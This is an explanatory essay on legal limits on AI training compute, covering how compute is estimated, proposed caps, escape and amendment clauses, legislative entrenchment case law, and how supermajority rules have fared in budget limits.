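# Escape clauses and amendment rules in binding limits on frontier training compute

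## What a binding compute limit is and how it can be loosened

A binding compute limit is a law or treaty that forbids anyone to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated amount of computation, meaning the additions and multiplications that chips carry out while the model learns from data. Governments have set similar numerical limits in law on public spending, taxes, the tonnage of navies and the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Many of these laws and treaties also include rules for exceeding the limit, changing it or leaving the arrangement.

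Anyone who drafts a compute limit must decide who can raise or lower it, whether an emergency suspends it, and whether a party can leave. These provisions strongly affect whether the limit still restrains anyone some years after its adoption.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, distinguishes two senses of "compute". One is the hardware, meaning chips, memory and the machines that hold them. The other is the amount of work the hardware does, and legal limits on training mostly use this sense. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). This is different from FLOP/s, or operations per second, which measures a chip's speed, just as the distance a car has travelled is different from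 its speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is ten times 10^24.

For language models a simple rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words into which developers cut the training text. The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards costs roughly twice as much again. Take a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11). It reaches 10^25 FLOP at about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 is about 1.0 × 10^25. A model twice that size gets there on half the text. (In designs that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, only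 the active ones count.)

A developer chooses both quantities before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether a planned run would break a limit. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists this as one reason compute appeals to regulators, along with the possibility of verifying the figure afterwards. Compute also tracks performance through fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the size of its prediction errors, although practical abilities follow compute less closely and sometimes jump. And because the largest training runs cost millions of dollars and usually need specialised hardware, a high limit doesn't affect small companies and university groups.

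The rule of thumb covers the main training run. Developers also do test runs before it and refine the model afterwards, and there is no agreed standard for which of these operations count. Published estimates usually include only the final pre-training run, the long pass through general data that gives a model its basic abilities. The European Union's AI Act counts all the compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the generation of synthetic training data. California's Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 proposal, would have treated a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations as a new model. These differences determine who must report under a law that only requires reporting, and which training is legal under a ban. A regulator could therefore loosen a ban without changing its numerical limit, for example by no longer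 counting the compute used to generate synthetic data.

### Caps and reporting thresholds

A compute cap makes it unlawful to train a model with more than a set amount of compute. A reporting threshold allows training above a set amount but imposes duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence, by which they mean AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until proper safeguards exist, potentially for decades. The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets a reporting threshold instead. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents,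 but may continue training.

The compute thresholds in laws now in force are reporting thresholds, as were those in the best-known American attempts at regulation. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced what *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the "first living example" of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order on entering office in January 2025. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, uses 10^26 operations to decide which developers must join a federal testing programme. Legisletter's summary of the bill, *S. 2938*, says developers who refuse would be fined at least $1 million a day. A developer who complies may still train a model of any size.

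A cap therefore needs a more accurate figure than a reporting threshold does. A reporting threshold set too low makes some developers complete a few unnecessary forms and tests. A cap set too low forbids harmless research, and one set too high allows the models it was meant to stop. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating the figure, because compute does not track every risk and better methods reduce the amount a given ability requires. That advice is hard to reconcile with a cap, which prohibits a training run solely because it exceeds the figure. Supporters of caps accept such a crude measure because of what they think is at stake. Scher and colleagues start from the claim that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction, and ask how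 governments should respond even if the chance were "only" ten per cent. A reader who thinks ten per cent is far too high will have little reason to prefer a cap to a reporting threshold.

### The caps proposed so far

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how inspectors could verify and enforce such agreements. Four of the eight specify compute thresholds, including a cap. These are the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Three of them add a lower threshold at which licensing or monitoring begins, and two also cap processing speed.

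| Proposal | Year | Cap on training compute (FLOP) | Lower threshold (FLOP) | Cap on speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 2025 | 10^24 | 10^22, monitoring | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2025 | 10^25 | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25, licensing | 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25, licensing | 10^20 |

The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. For the 100-billion-parameter model above, the range runs from about 1.7 trillion training tokens to about 1,700 trillion. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. At that pace, compute grows a thousandfold in four to five years. The lowest number in the table, the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, would cover much older models. During the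 development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, models began to do simple arithmetic better than chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

The sizes of the caps can also be a poor guide to which one would constrain a developer first. Under the plan by Miotti and colleagues, the cap on speed could well constrain a developer long before the cap on total compute, because computation at a steady 10^19 FLOP/s takes about three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the refinement of a model that already exists. Without a rule like this, a developer could keep improving a lawful model.

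A licensing requirement falls between a cap and a reporting threshold in strictness. Developers may train above the limit if they have a licence, so the strictness of the rule depends on how readily the licensing body grants one. The same figure, 10^25, is a reporting threshold in the EU, a licensing threshold in two of the proposals and a cap in a third.

### How a cap loses force

A cap can stop restraining anyone in several ways, and only some of them involve a change to its text.

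- Somebody uses an escape clause, a provision that allows developers to exceed the limit, or a government to suspend it, in stated circumstances while the limit itself stays law.
- A legislature, an agency or a conference of treaty parties raises the number or repeals it, following the amendment rule, which is the procedure for such changes.
- The law expires, either on a fixed date or on the fulfilment of a relaxation condition, a condition set in advance that raises or ends the limit.
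- A state leaves the treaty under its withdrawal clause, usually after a notice period, and the cap no longer binds that state.
- Enforcement lapses, so that the number still stands in the law while nobody inspects the data centres or prosecutes those who exceed it.
- The number stays fixed while algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, lets developers reach the unwanted capability with less compute than the cap allows.

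Amendment, withdrawal and the use of an escape clause all require somebody to act, normally on the record, and opponents can then contest the decision. Lapsed enforcement and technical drift require no decision, which makes them harder to notice and harder to blame on anyone. The remedies also conflict. A drafter who fears that a future government will raise the threshold will want to make it hard to change. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the threshold has to fall over time to keep covering the same dangerous capabilities, and a threshold that is hard to raise may also be hard to lower. One possible answer is to write rules that make it easy to lower but hard to raise.

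### Where matters stand in December 2026

No jurisdiction appears to have enacted a compute cap. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of the US legislative agenda by the law firm Crowell & Moring, dated 18 November, describes many federal AI bills and frameworks. Those that would ban or pause development are all still proposals.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the closest thing to a cap in that list. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on 3 September 2026 (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and introduced it in both houses on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines by what a system can do, such as exceeding human cognitive performance in most domains. It would also temporarily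 pause advanced AI, using a compute threshold. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports, from the sponsors' summary, that the pause applies to systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the outline that Sanders and Casar published at the time of the announcement, also included processes for reviewing models in this condition. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The 10^25 figure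 would therefore begin as a cap and become a licensing threshold when the pause ended.

On this description, the condition can be met without another vote on the pause itself. An administration that disliked the pause could presumably staff the department quickly and issue minimal rules. One that liked it could delay both steps, and Congress could prolong the pause by withholding the department's funding.

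Sanders had earlier taken the opposite approach in a bill to halt data-centre construction, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which has been before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation since 25 March. It would stop work on new AI data centres and upgrades to existing ones, including facilities used to develop or run AI models at scale and sites above 20 megawatts with very dense or liquid-cooled equipment. The bill limits hardware, so a developer with enough chips already installed could still train a model of any size. The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that provide for federal approval of AI products before release, spread the economic gains to workers, and ensure, among other things, that new data centres neither raise electricity bills nor worsen climate change. One of those laws would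 also have to end the moratorium expressly, so no agency could lift it by declaring the conditions met.

A third design allows training by default and limits it only in an emergency, whereas a cap with an escape clause would be lifted in one. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, training would stay lawful until the Secretary of Commerce finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" and suspends or restricts a company's work by emergency order. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the bill's Democratic co-author, Representative Lori Trahan, was reworking the text and might go ahead without her Republican partner.

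When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The pending bills also lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors of both the pause and the moratorium will have to reintroduce them.

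## Whether a statute can require a supermajority for its own repeal

If Congress passed a compute cap, a later Congress could repeal it by the same procedure. Supporters who feared this might add a clause requiring a two-thirds vote in both houses to lift the cap. Lawyers call this entrenchment, which means making a law harder to repeal than it was to pass. On the orthodox view in American and British law, such a clause in an ordinary statute doesn't bind a later legislature that has the votes to pass a new statute.

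### The orthodox argument

The reasoning goes in steps:

1. The constitution gives every legislature the same lawmaking power as the one before it.
2. That power includes repealing and amending existing statutes.
3. A statute that a simple majority could not repeal would leave the later legislature with less power than the earlier one had.
4. An ordinary statute cannot reduce a power that the constitution grants.
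5. A simple majority can therefore repeal any ordinary statute, including a clause in it that demands a supermajority.

The English jurist William Blackstone gave the classic defence of the principle that a legislature cannot bind its successors in the eighteenth century. A legislature, he wrote, "acknowledges no superior upon earth", and an earlier parliament that could bind the present one would be its superior. American courts adopted the principle. *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013), a post on the congressional law blog Point of Order, cites *Ohio Life Insurance & Trust Co. v. Debolt* (1853), in which the Supreme Court said that no legislature can "disarm their successors" of sovereign powers. In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), the Court held that Ohio's legislature could move a county seat even though an earlier law had "permanently established" it in the town of Canfield.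 Micheli's *Binding a Future Legislature* (2023) explains that California's Supreme Court applied the principle to a chamber's internal rules in *In re Collie* (1952), so neither house may adopt rules that its successors cannot change.

In practice, courts reach the same result through the last-in-time rule. When two statutes conflict and no reading can reconcile them, courts apply the later one.

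### The attack on it, and the replies

*Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule 2002), the best-known challenge to the rule against entrenchment, argues for discarding it altogether. Its main example is a statute that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds vote to repeal the ban. A simple majority could repeal the two-thirds requirement first and then the ban. If another clause protected the requirement, the majority could repeal that clause first. Posner and Vermeule's solution is a single clause that requires a two-thirds vote to repeal either the ban or the clause itself. A self-protecting statute is therefore at least logically possible, and the dispute is over whether the law allows one.

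They think the appeal to equal power proves nothing. If every legislature may bind its successors, every legislature has the same formal power. Earlier legislatures would have more influence in practice, but they always do, because fewer laws exist when they legislate. Congress may also write a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless a later majority passes it again, and nobody objects that this controls the future.

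Posner and Vermeule also reject the claim that entrenchment wrongs later majorities. If Congress replaces a park's concrete paths with gravel, a later majority that wants cyclists back has to pay for new paving, yet no one calls the gravel unconstitutional. Posner and Vermeule see no difference in principle between making a policy politically harder to reverse and making it more expensive to reverse. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though. A 55 per cent majority can repave the park if it is willing to spend the money, but it cannot meet a two-thirds requirement for repeal unless some of its opponents change sides.

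One argument for letting a statute require a supermajority for its own repeal is that it makes a government's commitments more credible. A lender will charge a government less interest if a later government can't repudiate the debt by a simple majority. The same reasoning could apply to limits on training compute, since a rival state has more reason to restrain its own developers if it expects American restraint to last.

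Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) defended the traditional rule in reply, in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*. Chemerinsky had already attacked the entrenchment of the Senate's filibuster rules in a 1997 article with Catherine Fisk, where they argued that such rules stop voters from governing themselves and legislators from adapting to present circumstances. Posner and Vermeule answered that this objection would also condemn constitutions, which frustrate present majorities too. But a constitution gets its authority from a far more demanding procedure than a statute does, and Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) rest much of their case on that difference in *Symmetric Entrenchment*.

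Rappaport and McGinnis argue that the original meaning of the US Constitution forbids legislative entrenchment, citing early comments by James Madison. Entrenchment would in effect let Congress amend the Constitution by majority vote. *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (Point of Order, 2013) quotes an earlier statement of this point, according to which a Senate rule against tax increases would work exactly as a constitutional ban would. Posner and Vermeule reply that an entrenched statute is different from an amendment because it cannot enlarge the government's powers or take away constitutional rights. That is true, but requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal a compute cap would still restrict a later Congress on this subject just as tightly as an amendment would.

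Rappaport and McGinnis also argue that the majority that enacts an entrenched rule should normally be as large as the majority needed to repeal it. Wider agreement tends to produce a better rule, which compensates for the danger of being stuck with it. By this standard, a cap that passed the Senate 51–49 should not require a two-thirds vote to repeal. A cap that passed with 70 votes could justify that requirement, although they would still hold that an ordinary statute is the wrong place for it.

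Posner and Vermeule say that a later statute that breaks an entrenchment is illegal, but they take no position on whether judges should strike it down. Sterk (2003) objects that this omission makes their argument incoherent. If no court would enforce the entrenchment, a developer that relied on the later statute would run little legal risk.

### Manner and form

Courts in parts of the Commonwealth have enforced a narrower kind of entrenchment. They distinguish laws that forbid a legislature to act on a subject from laws that set the procedure, or "manner and form", it must follow when it acts.

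The leading case is *Attorney-General for New South Wales v. Trethowan*. In 1929 the parliament of New South Wales provided that no bill to abolish its upper house, or to repeal this provision, could receive royal assent until voters had approved it in a referendum. After an election brought in a new government, both houses passed one bill to repeal the referendum requirement and another to abolish the upper house, without a referendum on either. Members of the upper house, including Arthur Trethowan, sued. The High Court of Australia ruled for them three to two in 1931, and the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal, agreed in 1932.

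Trethowan won because New South Wales was bound by a higher law, the British Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865. It let colonial legislatures make laws about their own constitution, powers and procedure, but only in the manner and form that existing law required. The Australia Act 1986 now imposes a similar condition on the Australian states, again only for laws about a parliament's constitution, powers or procedure, and a compute cap is not such a law. A two-thirds vote may also be harder to defend than a referendum. In *West Lakes v. South Australia* (1980), Chief Justice King warned that a special-majority requirement could at some point amount to giving up the power to legislate, rather than a procedure for using it.

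The Constitution, the only law above an Act of Congress in the United States, sets out how a bill becomes law and names the occasions that require a two-thirds vote, such as overriding a veto. It does not say that Congress may add others. Posner and Vermeule, who defend legislative entrenchment, accept that a statutory voting rule would be invalid if the Constitution makes majority voting compulsory, even if there is no rule against entrenchment. A clause requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal a compute limit could therefore fail even in a court that accepted their defense of entrenchment.

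### Britain's two-thirds rule for early elections

UK Parliament's *Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011* (2011) shows how a two-thirds rule fared in a parliament with no written constitution above it. A coalition government passed the Act to set five years between general elections. It allowed an earlier election if the House of Commons lost confidence in the government and no alternative won its confidence within 14 days, or if two thirds of the Commons voted for one. The two-thirds threshold included vacant seats, so the vote needed 434 of 650 members, and an abstention had the same effect as a vote against.

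The rule did not stop Theresa May in April 2017, when she asked for an early election and won the vote by 522 to 13, according to the House of Commons Library. Boris Johnson led a minority government and was trying to settle Britain's departure from the European Union. He asked for an early election three times in autumn 2019, failed each time, and then turned to an ordinary bill.

| Date in 2019 | Proposal | For | Against | Needed |
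|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September | motion under the 2011 Act | 298 | 56 | 434 |
| 9 September | motion under the 2011 Act | 293 | 46 | 434 |
| 28 October | motion under the 2011 Act | 299 | 70 | 434 |
| 29 October | one-off bill, final Commons vote | 438 | 20 | simple majority |

The bill became the Early Parliamentary General Election Act 2019 on 31 October, and the election took place on 12 December. The new Act called a single election outside the terms of the 2011 Act, which stayed in force. The bill did not need a two-thirds majority because the 2011 Act regulated motions of the Commons and placed no condition on later statutes.

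The two-thirds rule let Johnson's opponents block an early election by abstaining, but it delayed the election by only a day or so once most members wanted one. In September he probably lacked even a simple majority for an election against determined opposition, since 298 votes is well short of half the House. On 29 October the bill got 438 votes, four more than the old two-thirds threshold. The opposition Labour Party, which had mostly abstained on the earlier motions, changed its position once the European Union had agreed to postpone Britain's exit. The bill also fixed the polling day in law, whereas a successful motion would have left the date to the prime minister. Parliament repealed the 2011 Act in 2022 by ordinary statute.

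Congress could likewise bypass a compute cap without repealing it. If it wanted one very large training run, perhaps for a military project, it could authorise that run in a short statute and leave the cap in place for everyone else.

### New Zealand's reserved provisions

New Zealand entrenches part of its electoral law. The Electoral Act 1993 requires the support of 75 per cent of all members of parliament, or a majority in a referendum, to change the three-year term of parliament, the voting age, the method of voting or the rules for drawing electoral districts. This requirement does not cover the section that imposes it, so a simple majority could repeal that section and then change the rest, as in the bicycle example. Parliaments have nevertheless respected the arrangement since it was first introduced in 1956, apparently because of convention rather than legal force.

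In November 2022 the Green Party tried to extend entrenchment to water policy through an amendment by its MP Eugenie Sage to New Zealand Parliament's *Water Services Entities Bill* (2022). Repealing the section that kept water services in public ownership would have required 60 per cent of all members or a majority in a poll of electors. Here too, a simple majority could have repealed the protective clause itself. The governing Labour Party supported the amendment, and with the Greens it held just over 60 per cent of the seats. The House's rules required an entrenching clause to pass by the same majority it would require for repeal, so the clause met Rappaport and McGinnis's test of symmetry.

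The Three Waters entrenchment clause lasted about two weeks. The Otago Daily Times' *Govt to remove entrenchment clause from Three Waters* reported that the Law Society called it "constitutionally objectionable", and RNZ (2022) described warnings against using entrenchment for anything except electoral law. Scoop's *Government To Remove Entrenchment From Three Waters Legislation* reported that Chris Hipkins, the Leader of the House, called the clause "a mistake" and noted that entrenchment usually requires a 75 per cent majority. A government amendment of 6 December removed the clause, and Labour then passed the bill alone. A new government repealed the water legislation in 2024, but with the clause already gone, the repeal did not test whether it would have restrained that government.

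The different treatment of elections and water makes sense. Every party expects to be in opposition at some point, so every party benefits from election rules that a narrow majority won't rewrite against it. Opponents of a water ownership policy gain nothing by respecting the supermajority requirement. A compute cap looks much more like the water clause, at least until the main parties agree on it.

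### A two-thirds compute statute in Congress

Suppose a US statute forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP and requires a two-thirds vote in each house to amend or repeal any part of it, including that requirement. Lifting the cap would then take the same majorities as overriding a veto. A few years later, 230 representatives, 60 senators and the president want to repeal the statute, which is a majority in each house but less than two thirds in either.

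A later legislature could repeal the statute, including its supermajority requirement, by a simple majority. Under the last-in-time rule, a court would apply the repeal even if the requirement was worded to protect itself, because the orthodox objection is that the requirement has no authority over later legislatures, however well it is drafted.

Congress tried something similar on a small scale in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to restrain spending growth in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (Congressional Research Service, 2017) explains that the Act barred both houses from considering legislation that would weaken the board's savings targets. The Senate could waive the bar only by a vote of three fifths of its members. The House resolved on the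 opening days of the 2013, 2015 and 2017 Congresses not to apply the Act's special procedures to its own business. It could do so because such procedures count as rules of each chamber, even when they are written into a statute.

The Act also let Congress end the board's automatic powers through a special joint resolution, with prescribed wording, that a member had to introduce by 1 February 2017. Congress never enacted one. It abolished the board in an ordinary budget law in February 2018, which passed 71–28 in the Senate and 240–186 in the House, according to the Congressional Research Service. AJMC's *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018) notes that the board had never started work. Since 71 votes exceed three fifths of the Senate, the episode doesn't show whether 55 would have been enough.

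A majority that wanted to avoid an open repeal could permit larger runs "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Drafters can make this a little harder by stating that no later law overrides the cap unless it names the cap expressly. The National Emergencies Act has such a clause. Posner and Vermeule call it a partial entrenchment, since a simple majority can still repeal the law but has to do so visibly. But in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court said that a later Congress can depart by implication from a statute that preserves old criminal penalties unless a later Act expressly removes them. An express-repeal clause is still worth having because it makes an accidental or hidden repeal less likely, and a court will look hard for a reading that leaves the cap intact.

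Redefining a term is a less conspicuous way around a supermajority requirement. Posner and Vermeule imagine a legislature that declares every two-wheeled vehicle made after 1900 a "shmicycle", to which the bicycle ban does not apply. A compute law could similarly be amended so that only the main pre-training run counts as "training". A judge who considered the supermajority requirement binding would have to decide whether the new definition was a real clarification or a disguised repeal, which could be hard to tell when the definitions are technical.

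Congress could also leave the cap in place and stop paying for its enforcement. From December 2014, it barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws, though federal law still prohibited the drug. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), a federal appeals court held that this bar blocked prosecutions of people who fully complied with state law. The court also warned that Congress could restore the money and that prosecutors could then charge people for earlier conduct. That risk makes defunding less useful to a developer than repeal. A company that exceeded the cap during a gap in funding would still have committed an offence, and a later administration could prosecute it within the limitation period, normally five years for federal crimes.

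A cap has some protection from repeal even without a supermajority clause. A president who favours the cap can veto a repeal, and opponents then need the same two-thirds vote that the imaginary statute would require. The filibuster lets 41 senators block a repeal even when the president wants it. Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish formal entrenchment, in which a legal rule makes change harder, from functional entrenchment, which comes from political and institutional obstacles. A cap with a well-staffed agency and organised supporters may last longer than one that has only a two-thirds clause.

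### Stronger places to put the rule

A constitutional amendment would bind a later Congress. Two thirds of both houses must propose it and three quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, must ratify it, and undoing it takes another amendment. Other constitutions can be much easier to amend. Versteeg and Zackin use evidence from democratic national constitutions and American state constitutions, many of which legislators and voters revise often, to dispute the usual view that constitutions exist chiefly to protect broad principles from change.

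Congress can weaken even a constitutional amendment by ordinary legislation if a statute sets the amendment's numbers. The Eighteenth Amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" from 1920, and Congress set the limit at 0.5 per cent alcohol. In March 1933 it allowed beer of 3.2 per cent by ordinary legislation, and the beer went on sale in April, eight months before the states ratified the repeal of Prohibition. Writing a training limit of 10^26 operations into a constitutional amendment would prevent Congress from raising it by statute. Lowering it would also require another amendment, a serious drawback if better training methods make smaller runs dangerous.

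A chamber's own rules are easier to adopt. The House or Senate could require a supermajority before it considers any bill that raises the cap, much as Congress does with some budget rules. Point of Order notes that chambers can also require hearings, waiting periods and other hurdles for legislation. But the House has to adopt its rules again every two years. The Senate's rules continue from one Congress to the next and formally require a supermajority to end debate on changing them. In 2002, Posner and Vermeule presented this as a classic entrenchment that later Senates had obeyed. But in 2013 a simple majority of senators reinterpreted the rule on ending debate so that most nominations no longer needed 60 votes, and in 2017 another majority extended this to Supreme Court nominations. A majority could do the same for bills.

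A treaty would make the limit an obligation to other countries as well. Two thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify a treaty, and Congress cannot cancel the international obligation by passing a statute. Within the United States, however, a later statute overrides an earlier treaty. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Chae Chan Ping v. United States* (1889), upholding a ban on the return of Chinese labourers despite treaties with China. The treaty in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) required three quarters of a tribe's adult men to consent before the tribe gave up land. Congress legislated without that consent, and the Court refused to intervene. A simple majority could therefore legalise larger training runs under domestic law while the treaty still bound the United States under international law, leaving the other parties to respond to the breach.

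## How supermajority rules have worked in spending and tax limits

For decades, Congress and the American states have used supermajority rules to protect limits on public money. Some of these rules protect spending limits, meaning legal ceilings on spending, deficits or debt. Others make it harder to raise taxes. Congress rewrote or bypassed several federal limits within two years, while some state limits have stayed in force for three or four decades.

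### Whose vote decides

Line up 100 senators by how much they want to lift a limit, from senator 1, the most eager, to senator 100, the most opposed. A bill to lift the limit gains votes in that order, so the number of votes it needs tells its sponsors how far down the line they must go. Political scientists call the last senator they must persuade the pivotal voter. (The example leaves out the vice-president's casting vote and the president's veto.)

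| Votes required | Pivotal senator for raising the limit | Pivotal senator for lowering it |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 51 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 41 |
| 67 | 67 | 34 |

Suppose 55 senators want to raise a compute cap. They have enough votes if the threshold is 51, but they need five more if it is 60 and twelve more if it is 67. With a threshold of 60, the hardest of those five to persuade can ask for something in return, such as stricter inspections.

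The same rule restrains senators who want to lower the cap. They gather votes from the other end of the line, starting with senator 100, and need everyone down to senator 41 to reach 60 votes. If senators 41 to 60 are content with the current cap, nobody can raise or lower it. When the rule requires 67 votes, this middle group grows from 20 senators to 34. A supermajority rule therefore makes a cap that has become too loose as hard to change as one that is too strict. A one-way rule avoids this, for example by requiring 67 votes to raise the cap and 51 to lower it.

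How hard it is to get 60 Senate votes to change a limit also depends heavily on what happens if no bill passes. Under many spending limits, inaction brings automatic cuts or a default on the government's debts. Few senators want either, so the votes can be easy to find. A compute cap, by contrast, would stay where it is.

### The deficit targets of 1985

The federal deficit reached $212 billion in fiscal year 1985, or 5.1 per cent of national output. Senators Phil Gramm, Warren Rudman and Ernest Hollings attached a deficit-reduction plan to a bill that raised the debt limit, and Congress passed it in December 1985. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) describes how the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act worked. The Act set a maximum deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991. If the projected deficit was too high, the president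 had to order sequestration, which means automatic cuts at a uniform percentage, half from defence and half from other programmes. The Act exempted Social Security, Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and some other programmes, so the rest would face deeper cuts. Gramm later said that he and his colleagues never wanted the cuts to happen and had intended the threat of them to force a compromise.

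In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the trigger for the cuts because it let an official of the legislative branch dictate action to the president. Congress repaired the trigger in a 1987 Act that also raised the targets and delayed the deadline for a balanced budget by two years, to 1993.

| Fiscal year | 1985 target ($bn) | 1987 target ($bn) | Actual deficit ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | | 221 |
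| 1987 | 144 | | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The actual deficits come from the government's historical budget tables. Only the 1987 result fell within the $10 billion margin that the law allowed in most years, and Congress could take only limited credit for it. The Los Angeles Times' *Balanced Budget Proves Elusive* cited Congressional Budget Office projections that attributed more than three quarters of that year's expected improvement to outside forces such as economic growth and low interest rates.

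*Budget Sequesters* (Keith, 2004) lists three rounds of cuts that presidents ordered under the deficit targets. Only the first, $11.7 billion for 1986, took full effect. A budget agreement replaced the $20 billion round for 1988 after two months, and a later law reduced the $16.1 billion round for 1990 to about $4.6 billion. In those three years the deficit exceeded its target by about $60 billion on average.

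The law also compared its target with the wrong figure, a projection made in August, before the fiscal year began. An optimistic forecast could therefore satisfy it, as could selling an asset or moving a payment into another year. By October 1989, Hollings himself was complaining in the Los Angeles Times (1989) that Congress used the law "as a shield to hide behind".

A year later the budget office projected a deficit of $147.3 billion against a target of $64 billion. The law now required cuts of 34.7 per cent in the defence programmes it covered and 31.6 per cent in the others. President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders instead agreed on a five-year plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion, and Congress replaced the fixed targets.

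### The controls that replaced them

The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 capped discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year. It also introduced a pay-as-you-go rule, which barred new laws on taxes or on benefits such as Medicare from increasing the deficit when taken together. These rules covered only what Congress decided, whereas a recession can push a deficit over its target even if Congress does nothing. They also protected savings that Congress had just enacted.

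They lasted much better. Congress extended them in 1993 and 1997, and they triggered automatic cuts only twice, both for 1991. One round resulted from a drafting error, which Congress corrected. The other cut $13 from every million dollars in the affected accounts, or $1.4 million in total. The budget was in surplus from 1998 to 2001, though much of that was due to a strong economy and tax increases.

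Congress followed the budget limits less strictly once it had a surplus to spend. *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2001) reports that the rules would have required cuts of $6.8 billion in discretionary spending for 2000 and $10.5 billion in benefit programmes for 2001. Congress passed special laws to prevent these cuts. The caps expired in 2002, and that December Congress set the remaining pay-as-you-go balances to zero.

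### The Senate's 60-vote waiver

Congress also enforces budget limits while debating a bill. A senator can raise a point of order, an objection that the bill or an amendment breaks a budget rule, and if the objection succeeds, the bill or amendment usually fails. The Senate can vote to waive the rule, but the required majority varies by rule, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *Budget Points Of Order*. Waiving the rule that protects the Social Security surplus takes three fifths of all senators, normally 60, while a simple majority can waive a rule about economic assumptions. In the House, a simple majority can set such objections aside.

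The 60-vote waiver adds little protection against an ordinary bill, which already needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. It has more effect on amendments and on reconciliation bills, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. If no senator objects, a bill that breaks the rule goes ahead.

### The Budget Control Act caps

Congress brought back caps on discretionary spending in the Budget Control Act of 2011, which ended a standoff over the debt limit. The Act capped defence and non-defence spending separately until 2021. It also set up a joint committee of Congress to find further savings, and provided for lower caps if Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion of them. The committee failed, and the caps fell by roughly $90 billion a year.

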